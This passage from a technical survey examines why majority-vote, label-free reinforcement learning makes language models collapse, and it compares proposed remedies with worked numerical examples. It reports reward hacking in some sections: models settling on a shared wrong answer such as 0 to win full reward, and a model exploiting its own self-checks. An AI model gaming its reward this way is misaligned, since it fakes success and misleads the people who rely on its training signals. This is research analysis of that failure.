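| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 | 56.7 |

In 20 of the 21 possible pairs among the seven models, the model that collapsed later also gained more from true rewards. In the remaining pair, both models gained equally. That is a strong link for such a small sample, but five of the seven are Qwen models, and the other two are weak models from two different families.

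The pass@k measure orders 17 of the 20 pairs correctly. In two of the other three, the gains from true rewards differ by only about half a point, or roughly four to six of 960 responses. The claim that the collapse step predicts better than pass@k therefore rests mainly on one pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B-Base.

These values also conflict with the comparison of 11 models, in which the larger model lasts longer within both Qwen generations and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapses before the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B. Different settings probably don't explain the conflict, because the settings that He and colleagues found best for majority voting were their defaults. Chance differences between runs may explain some of it. If so, a single run is not a reliable way to rank similar models.

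### What the test costs

To reduce the compute the test needs, He and colleagues cut the mini-batch size to one, which speeds up collapse. The seven models then collapsed at steps 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195. If these values follow the order of the table, the fast test ranks 18 of the 20 pairs correctly, about as many as pass@k. It also fails to separate the weakest models. OLMo collapses later than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which gained about nine times as much from true rewards.

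The seven fast runs total 662 steps. He et al. assume 32 questions per step, eight rollouts per question and 7,000 tokens per rollout, for a total of 1.19 billion tokens. One pass of true-reward training for each model would take 6.66 billion, so they report a 5.6-fold saving. But their default batch has 64 questions, and if the fast runs used that, the saving falls to 2.8-fold. Counted the same way, pass@256 on the 30 AIME problems would take about 0.38 billion tokens for all seven models, less than a third of their figure for the collapse test.

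Measuring the collapse step requires an answer key for the training questions, because reward accuracy depends on the true answers, although He et al. say that the test needs no true answers. The flip rate can be measured without a key.

An experimenter could probably get around this by recording the step at which the majority-vote reward passes 99%. The reward approaches one in a collapse, and a small model whose answers suddenly agree with each other on every contest problem has almost certainly not solved them all. He and colleagues don't test this substitute, and it would mislead for a model strong enough to solve nearly all of the training set.

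### Mathematics, science and graph tasks

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems, science problems, and two kinds of computer-generated graph puzzle that are rare in pretraining data. They built a separate training set for each model by sampling 16 responses to every question, keeping the questions with 1 to 15 correct responses, and selecting questions as evenly as possible across those 15 counts.

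This filter required an answer key, but it makes the models easier to compare. A model with enough questions at every level started at about 50% accuracy on its own training set, so if it then failed, it wasn't simply because its questions were too hard.

Rahman and colleagues trained models with majority voting on 1,024 questions, using 16 responses in each vote and eight of those in the update. They conclude that the method works only for mathematics-specialised models, but they base this on the only model that improved, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its majority-vote reward rose.

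Qwen2.5-3B collapsed on science after 500 steps, or about 31 passes over its questions. By step 846, it was answering 0 to unrelated questions. On a question about how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another, about the maximum speed of a wheel under a driving torque and a resisting one, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All the rollouts gave the same answer, so each received the full reward.

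Here the model kept reasoning and only its final answers went wrong, whereas in the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw on DAPO, the model stopped reasoning altogether. *Don't Peek at the Answer* similarly found that majority-vote collapse is concentrated in the final-answer tokens, which offer the most direct way to raise the reward. Measured accuracy can therefore fall to zero while a model is still able to solve many of the problems.

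Another experiment suggests that wrong labels alone did not cause this collapse. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true answers with the model's most common wrong answer among 96 responses, the label that majority voting would supply when the majority is wrong, and kept these labels fixed during training. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while the Llama models got worse once half were wrong. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast however many labels were wrong, so it learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

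If Qwen models can tolerate so many fixed wrong labels, the danger of majority voting may come from labels that change along with the model. This fits Shafayat and colleagues' finding that freezing the labels made training stable. But the runs with fixed wrong labels normally lasted 496 steps, and Qwen2.5-3B collapsed under majority voting only after 500, so longer runs might also have failed.

### How quickly the training reward saturates

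Rahman and colleagues propose a way to predict which models will learn from weak rewards like these. They train a model on a few questions and find its saturation step, the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of the run's maximum. They ignore the last 50 steps to avoid end effects. In their account, a model that saturates slowly is learning methods that transfer to new questions, while one that saturates quickly is memorising answers.

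They measured this with true rewards on eight questions. The table gives the improvement on two benchmarks between the start of training and the saturation step:

| Training questions | Model | Saturation step | Gains in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | MATH-500: 29.7; AMC: 18.7 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | MATH-500: 32.1; AMC: 12.7 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | MATH-500: 10.8; AMC: 8.8 |
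| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | SCP-Hard: 14.5; GPQA: 16.9 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | SCP-Hard: 6.4; GPQA: 13.3 |
| Science | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | SCP-Hard: 1.8; GPQA: 11.9 |
| Graph puzzles | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | Quantum Lock: 8.3; Largest Island: 19.8 |
| Graph puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | Quantum Lock: 10.1; Largest Island: 1.8 |

Models that saturated later usually gained more, with two exceptions. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained slightly more on MATH-500 than the specialised model did, perhaps because learning the answer format helped it more. On the Quantum Lock puzzles, Llama gained more than Qwen although it saturated five times as fast.

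This measure is a less reliable guide to majority voting. With true rewards, the training reward can reach its maximum only if the model gets the training questions right. Under a majority vote, agreement on wrong answers is enough, so a rapid rise can reflect that agreement instead. An experimenter would therefore have to measure saturation with true answers first, then use it to predict the result of a separate majority-vote run. The model that saturated most slowly on mathematics and science was also the one that majority voting helped, which fits such a prediction. However, Rahman and colleagues don't give a saturation step above which majority voting is safe, and one model that improved isn't enough to set that threshold.

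The two predictors also give opposite rankings. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B does better than Qwen2.5-1.5B by the saturation step (302 against 170) but worse by the collapse step (160 against 221). Both groups trained these models by majority vote, but Rahman and colleagues first removed every question that the model never solved, while He and colleagues used all of DAPO. The specialised model may be robust only on questions it can sometimes solve, in which case robustness would depend on both the model and the training set.

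### Teaching Llama to hold out

Rahman and colleagues then tried to make a weak model behave like a strong one. They started from Llama-3.2-3B and varied two kinds of preparation. One was further pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The other was fine-tuning on 43,500 mathematics problems, either with full reasoning traces or with only the final written solutions. Afterwards, they trained each version on mathematics by majority vote:

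| Preparation | Result of majority-vote training |
|---|---|
| Meta's own instruction tuning | No improvement, or a loss |
| Solutions only | No improvement, or a loss |
| Reasoning traces | Modest gains |
| Mathematics pretraining, then solutions only | No substantial gain |
| Mathematics pretraining, then reasoning traces | Largest gains |

The version with mathematics pretraining and reasoning traces also did best when trained on eight questions with true answers and when trained with 70% of the labels wrong.

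This is the best evidence in either paper, because it changes one model instead of comparing models with different histories. It shows that the weakness isn't built into the Llama architecture. It also suggests why DeepSeek's distilled model was the one model that didn't collapse in the comparison by He and colleagues, since it had both mathematics pretraining and training on reasoning traces. The Tulu version of Llama had fine-tuning but no comparable mathematics pretraining, and it still collapsed, though later than its base model.

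The reasoning traces reintroduce true answers, because Rahman and colleagues kept only traces that ended in a correct one. The model therefore had 43,500 verified solutions before label-free training began. The solutions-only version used the same problems, which rules out the answers alone as the cause. But the traces contained nearly four times as many tokens and taught the model to write much longer responses, and either difference could have contributed. The runs may also have been too short to show a collapse. If they lasted the usual 496 steps, they ended just before the point where Qwen2.5-3B collapsed on science.

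### Entropy and diversity

Both papers find evidence against the idea that models collapse because they explore too little. He and colleagues found that the base models collapsed sooner despite their higher entropy. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama improved less than Qwen, although its responses to its training questions were more diverse, even after the training reward had saturated.

However, diversity here is not the same thing as entropy. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o group 16 responses by their method of solution, and then scored how the responses were distributed over the groups. The score is:

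(N − 1)/(K − 1)

K is the number of groups, and N is the number of equally large groups that would have the same Shannon entropy. The score is 1 if the 16 responses split evenly between two methods (N and K are both 2), and it is also 1 if they use 16 different methods (N and K are both 16). The score therefore reflects how evenly a model uses its methods more than how many it has, so Llama's higher score doesn't necessarily mean it explored more.

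Ding's theory gives another possible explanation for the entropy result. A base model that is uncertain about its answers has more problems in the unstable range, so high initial uncertainty would contribute to collapse directly. But uncertainty about tokens is only a rough guide to uncertainty about answers, because a model can word the same solution in many ways.

### Accuracy, confidence or faithful reasoning

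Some models start with more correct majority answers than others. This surely matters when a model locks in its first answers, but it doesn't explain well why some models collapse and others don't. Rahman and colleagues gave each model questions of similar difficulty for that model, and the outcomes still differed. In Ding's simulations, runs collapsed even though 80% of the initial majorities were right.

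He et al. attribute the difference to how well a model's confidence tracks its correctness, which is separate from its accuracy. Suppose two models' majority answers are each correct on half of the questions. The first model gives its majority answer 90% of the time when that answer is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. The second gives its majority answer 50% of the time in both cases. Their labels are equally accurate, but only the first model's confidence helps distinguish right labels from wrong ones.

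This may not prevent a collapse. By the earlier calculation, an answer that ignores the question starts to win votes once its share exceeds s/(1 + s), where s is the majority answer's share of the ordinary responses. For the model whose confidence tracks correctness, that threshold is 17% on the questions it gets wrong, compared with 33% on every question for the other model. A shortcut could therefore start winning votes sooner in the better-calibrated model.

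He and colleagues use the collapse step to measure this match between confidence and correctness, so a late collapse can't also be evidence that the match prevents collapse. A fair test would measure, before training, how well majority share predicts correctness and compare that with how many steps each model trains before collapsing.

Rahman and colleagues instead emphasise faithful reasoning, meaning that the written steps support the final answer, whether or not that answer is right. They had OpenAI's o3 model judge this for 16 responses to each of eight training questions at several points in training. On mathematics, the share of correct answers that followed from the written reasoning was far lower for Llama than for Qwen. Fine-tuning Llama on reasoning traces raised its share, and majority voting then worked better.

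The pattern is less clear on science, where nearly all of the models' correct answers followed from their reasoning, yet only one model improved under majority voting. To separate the models there, Rahman and colleagues had to combine the two measures by scoring diversity only among faithful responses. They also describe faithfulness as a property a model has before reinforcement learning, but their comparison of Qwen and Llama tracks it during training. A model that is memorising answers will naturally write reasoning that doesn't support them, so low faithfulness could be a symptom of the failure rather than a cause. The experiment with reasoning traces makes a causal role more plausible, but the traces changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of faithfulness.

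Before training, Wilson and colleagues compared the updates from majority votes with those from true answers in three Qwen and two Llama models. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction in all five models, so the votes did not mislead Llama at the start. But the useful signal shared across questions was weaker in Llama. When they split the questions in half and computed a true-answer update from each half, the two updates had a cosine of only 0.37 and 0.44 in the Llama models, compared with 0.61 to 0.84 in the Qwen models. This would leave Llama with less to counter errors that build up later in training, but they followed only a Qwen model beyond the first step.

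## Attempts to stop a wrong majority from winning

Preparing a model better before this training can delay the failure, as training on reasoning traces did for Llama. Several groups have instead changed how the vote works or how the model is updated. Their results help explain the failure, because removing a suspected cause shows how much it matters.

A remedy might correct the label on a question whose population majority is wrong. It might only slow lock-in, so that other answers survive longer. Or, like early stopping, it might prevent the whole model from collapsing without correcting its wrong majorities. The average score could rise in any of these cases, so a higher score does not show which one occurred.

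### Checks from outside the vote

Liao and colleagues' method, T3RL, checks answers by running code. A second language model reads the question and one rollout, then writes a short Python program to work out the answer. If the program's output matches the rollout's final answer, the rollout counts as verified and gets five votes instead of one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label, and the rest of the loop stays the same.

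This can overturn the wrong majority in the earlier example of eight rollouts:

| Final answer | Rollouts | Verified | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 15 (right) | 3 | 2 | 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 |
| 9 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With only one verified rollout, 15 would still win by seven votes to four. But if the checker also approved two of the rollouts ending in 12, that answer would win by 12 votes to 11.

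The checker can make such a mistake if it misreads the question the same way the model does. Suppose three couples meet, and each of the six people shakes hands once with everyone else, including their own partner, for a total of 15 handshakes. In a familiar version of this puzzle, partners don't shake hands and the answer is 12. If the model and the checker both misread the question as the familiar version, the program correctly computes 12 and all four rollouts ending in 12 pass, so the vote is 20 to 3 for 12.

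The label was wrong anyway, so this does no further harm. But if five rollouts had ended in the correct answer, 15, and three in 12, the checker would have made 12 win by 15 votes to 5. Running code catches calculation errors, but not a misreading of the question that the code repeats. Liao and colleagues tell the checker to recompute the answer from the question and not to trust the rollout, but they also let it use the rollout as a hint about the method, so it can pick up a misreading from there too.

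T3RL beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks, by 0.6 to 5 points. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8%, compared with 15.8% under majority voting. The checker, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, scored only 1.7% on that exam, so it can't have supplied many correct answers. Its skill at writing code probably mattered more, because the gain shrank to less than a point, with a score of 16.7%, when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B checked its own rollouts.

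Most wrong majorities survived the checks. With 16 votes from the untrained model, the label was right on 19.2% of the AIME problems without the checks and on 20.8% with them. Liao and colleagues' figures imply that the checker approved about half of the correct rollouts and a fifth of the wrong ones, which helps explain the small gain. On average, a correct rollout was worth 3 votes and a wrong one 1.8, so a right answer still needed about 60% as many rollouts as the leading wrong answer. Checks this noisy can overturn a narrow wrong majority but will usually leave a large one in place.

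T3RL scored lower than plain voting on all three benchmarks when it used a half-billion-parameter checker, because the checker often just printed the rollout's own answer or wrote code that didn't run.

The checker helped most clearly on the two-character logic puzzles, where majority voting had lowered accuracy. It translated each solution into logical constraints, and a solver program tested them. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, so the solver probably corrected many wrong labels. A reliable check can therefore correct errors that more votes can't. However, the mathematics runs used at most 500 problems, so they provide little evidence about collapse on large training sets.

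He and colleagues tried a check that uses no tool. In the Countdown task, a model combines a few given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 of these problems and tested them on 1,000 others. After writing a solution, the model answered a second prompt about whether the solution was correct, and that answer became the reward.

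The experiment also used a true scoring function, a program that evaluates each expression exactly. This program supplied the rewards for a comparison run and measured the accuracy of the models and of their rewards. It could not have set the self-verified rewards, although the description of the method can be read that way, because those rewards became less accurate around step 200 and exact scores would have stayed accurate.

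He and colleagues think the model was exploiting its own checks at that point. Reward accuracy then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the true reward kept rising. The recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because if a checker approves everything, its reward accuracy equals the model's accuracy and rises whenever the model improves. The rise in true reward is more convincing, because such a checker would produce no updates.

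Both models did better with self-verification than with the confidence reward from the single-problem experiments. The smaller base model learned with only one of two checking prompts, while its instruction-tuned version learned with both and went from just over 60% to over 80%. There was no majority-vote run for comparison. Countdown also favours self-verification, because the task is hard to misread and an expression is much easier to check than to find. A model that confidently misreads a contest problem would probably approve its own mistake.

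### Changing which answers earn a reward

A method without outside evidence has only the model's votes and probabilities, which generally aren't enough to show that a population majority is wrong. The method can still treat doubtful majorities more cautiously, as TTRL-Guard does when the majority answer keeps changing.

Yan and colleagues reward the most common answer only if it appears in at least 37.5% of the sampled responses and leads the second most common by more than 12.5 percentage points. They penalise an answer if it appears in fewer than 12.5% of the responses and the model was at least as uncertain as usual for that question when writing those responses. The size of each reward or penalty depends on the answer's share, and a small extra term favours responses written with less uncertainty.

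In the example of eight rollouts, the answer 12 leads 15 by exactly 12.5 percentage points, which is just short of what the reward requires. The answer 9 has exactly 12.5% of the rollouts, so it isn't penalized. Only the uncertainty term remains, and GRPO enlarges it by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. On such a question, the model therefore trains entirely on its own confidence. If six of the eight rollouts had ended in 12, the method would have rewarded that wrong answer.

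Withholding doubtful rewards wasn't enough by itself. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-3B scored 8.4% with the full method and 2.6% with majority voting. Without the penalties it scored 1.2%, less than the untrained model's 1.9%. The full method's lead amounts to about two problems, but the results suggest that the model had too little to learn from when the method rejected most majorities.

The evidence that the method preserves alternatives is better. When Yan and colleagues trained the model on AIME 2025 and tested it on AMC, its pass@16 fell from 67.5% to 54.2% with majority voting, but only to 60.2% with their method.

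The method may also have prevented a collapse in accuracy. On the physics-based problems of Minerva, Qwen2.5-Math-7B peaked at 14.5% under majority voting and then got much worse. With selective labels, it reached 41.6%. Before this training, it had scored 10.1%, less than half the smaller general model's score, so much of the gain may have come from learning to give answers in the expected form. The smaller model did slightly worse on Minerva with selective labels than with majority voting, probably because its answers varied too much to meet the thresholds.

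Another way to protect a minority answer is to give it part of the reward. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) treats every answer to a question as a possible label and gives more weight to the more frequent ones. If no answer appears in at least three of 16 rollouts, the method penalises all the rollouts equally. It also reduces the influence of questions on which the untrained model's answers rarely agreed.

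The effect of the soft labels is easy to calculate if the weights equal the vote shares, a simpler rule than the curve they used:

| Final answer | Rollouts | GRPO advantage, majority label | GRPO advantage, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 4 | +1 | +0.16 |
| 15 (right) | 3 | −1 | −0.06 |
| 9 (wrong) | 1 | −1 | −0.46 |

The right answer loses far less than before, but the wrong majority still gains the most. These soft labels slow lock-in but don't reverse it. If all three labels had equal weight, the rare answer 9 would gain the most, which fits the finding that training collapsed even sooner with equal weights.

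Yu and colleagues also gave RESTRAIN one of the hardest tests for collapse, training Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems. Majority voting collapsed after about 50 steps, while RESTRAIN stayed stable to about step 1,600, where the plotted curves end. Across six benchmarks, RESTRAIN averaged 51.0%, compared with 42.2% for majority voting and 51.4% for training on true answers. When they replaced the soft labels with majority labels and kept everything else the same, training collapsed and the average fell to 37.5%, slightly below the untrained model. Rewarding only the majority answer therefore seems to be an important cause of collapse.

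Over a third of the 8.8-point gain came from a single multiple-choice test, MMLU-STEM, which makes the result less impressive. The method's sensitivity to the vote threshold and the size of the penalty also weakens the result, because Yu and colleagues compared different values by their accuracy on the benchmarks, which can't be done without an answer key.

The method in *Beyond Majority Voting* gives an answer no advantage for being common. It groups the rollouts by final answer, takes one from each group and summarises it. The model then compares the summaries and chooses the most plausible solution as the pseudo-label. In the example, 12, 15 and 9 would each appear once, so 15 could win however many rollouts ended in 12.

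This method could overturn a large majority, whether that majority is wrong or right. It depends on the model recognising a good solution that it rarely produces, and the model may judge the candidates with the same misconception that produced the wrong majority. On AIME 2024, the method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points higher than with majority voting. That is encouraging, but the advantage over majority voting is under three problems on one small exam, and it doesn't show how often the model's choice was better than the vote.

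### Changing the update

The method in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* addresses only unlucky votes. Haoyu Wang and colleagues use direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses and makes the first more likely relative to the second. Here, the first response gives the chosen answer and the second gives a different one. When the majority share is low, the method gives more weight to pairs in which the model already favours the first response. The model needs little change to fit those pairs, so the update is smaller.

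For example, suppose the model favours the chosen answer with a strength of 0.8 in one pair and 0.4 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pair's push is at most its weight times the gap between its strength and 1, which is 0.2 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second. If the base setting is 1, a nearly unanimous vote gives the pairs weights of about 67% and 33%, for a total push of at most 0.33. If the majority share is one quarter, the weights become 94% and 6%, and the maximum total push falls to 0.22.

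The method also stores a question's rollouts the first time they all agree. If a later vote favours a different answer, it trains on the stored rollouts instead. This can stop the model from forgetting a right answer, but it also makes a unanimous wrong answer harder to correct. Without the stored rollouts, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58.4% to 56.3%, so storing them helped overall in that run.

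Haoyu Wang and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best of three other label-free methods in 24 of 30 settings. The scores show 18 clear wins, four ties and six losses, so the count reaches 24 only if it includes two AIME 2025 settings in which every method collapsed. On that exam, the method didn't beat majority voting with any of the five models. It tied with one and lost with two, and both methods collapsed with the other two. Their theory would predict this result, because smaller updates can't correct a majority that starts out wrong.

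The cautious method worked much better against collapse across questions. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, where majority voting had sharply lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the cautious method raised it from 39.5% to 45.3%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct collapsed under majority voting but improved slightly under the cautious method. These scores are from the end of training, so they include any late decline.

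*Don't Peek at the Answer* argues that collapse is concentrated in the final-answer tokens, and tests this with a method called OM-GRPO. The method still bases rewards on the final answers but leaves the answer tokens out of the update, so training can make an answer more likely only by changing the reasoning or formatting around it.

The rewards differ from a plain vote in two other ways. Each rollout earns a reward equal to its answer's share, and the model adds extra votes by reading pairs of rollouts and giving only a final answer. Eight rollouts form 56 ordered pairs, so the pool has 64 answers. The extra votes made the most common answer correct more often, so they may have corrected some wrong majorities. Masking alone wouldn't correct them, because if most rollouts reason their way to 12, the update still strengthens that reasoning.

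A test of partial masking provides the best evidence about the cause of collapse. When the answer tokens received a quarter of their normal update from the answer reward, training stayed stable. At half, accuracy gradually declined, and at three quarters it quickly collapsed. Removing the mask while keeping the other changes also brought the collapse back. Direct updates to the answer tokens were therefore an important cause of collapse in these runs, regardless of how often the majority was wrong.

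These runs used 7,500 MATH problems, with 128 questions per step and eight rollouts per question. The standard six passes take about 350 steps, and a longer test of ten passes takes about 590. The model stayed stable throughout, while majority voting collapsed. The best-tuned majority-vote run by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 steps but used smaller batches, so it processed about 64,000 questions, compared with 75,000 in the ten-pass test. The ten-pass test was therefore reasonably long, but it was not especially hard, since Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse on MATH even without a mask, and the models had at most seven billion parameters. In Ding's small networks, preventing a constant answer sometimes led to a different kind of collapse, so a longer run on DAPO would be a useful test.

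Masking also seems to slow lock-in. After majority-vote training on AIME 2024, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a pass@1 and a pass@16 of 6.7%, so it always solved the same two problems and no others. With OM-GRPO, its pass@1 was 8.8% and its pass@16 was 23.3%, the same as before training. The model could still solve seven problems at least occasionally.

### Gains on the hardest exams

AIME is the closest thing to a common test of these methods, though the models and years differ. The table compares each with majority voting on the same model:

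| Remedy | Model and exam | Majority voting | With the remedy | Difference in problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code checks | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 2024 | 15.8% | 20.8% | +1.5 |
| Self-reflection | Qwen3-8B, 2024 | 46.7% | 55.8% | +2.7 |
| Selective labels, 32 votes | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 2025 | 16.8% | 26.9% | +3.0 |
| Selective labels, 64 votes | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 2025 | 19.0% | 22.8% | +1.1 |
| Soft labels and penalties | Qwen3-4B-Base, 2025 | 8.3% | 17.9% | +2.9 |
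| Smaller updates | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2025 | 17.4% | 13.3% | −1.2 |
| Masked answers | Qwen2.5-7B, 2025 | 6.3% | 7.5% | +0.4 |

No gain is larger than about three problems. In the two rows for selective labels, majority voting scored higher with twice as many votes, but selective labels scored lower by more than one problem. More votes should, if anything, have made the labels steadier, so chance differences between runs may be about as large as some of the gains.

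The soft-label run trained on DAPO, not the exam, so it can't have gained by locking in better answers to the exam problems. Its advantage probably comes partly from avoiding the early collapse of the majority-vote run. The other runs trained on the exam, so they could have gained by correcting a few wrong majorities or by keeping right answers that plain voting lost. To tell which, an experimenter would have to follow each problem from its first vote to its final answer, as Lin and colleagues did.
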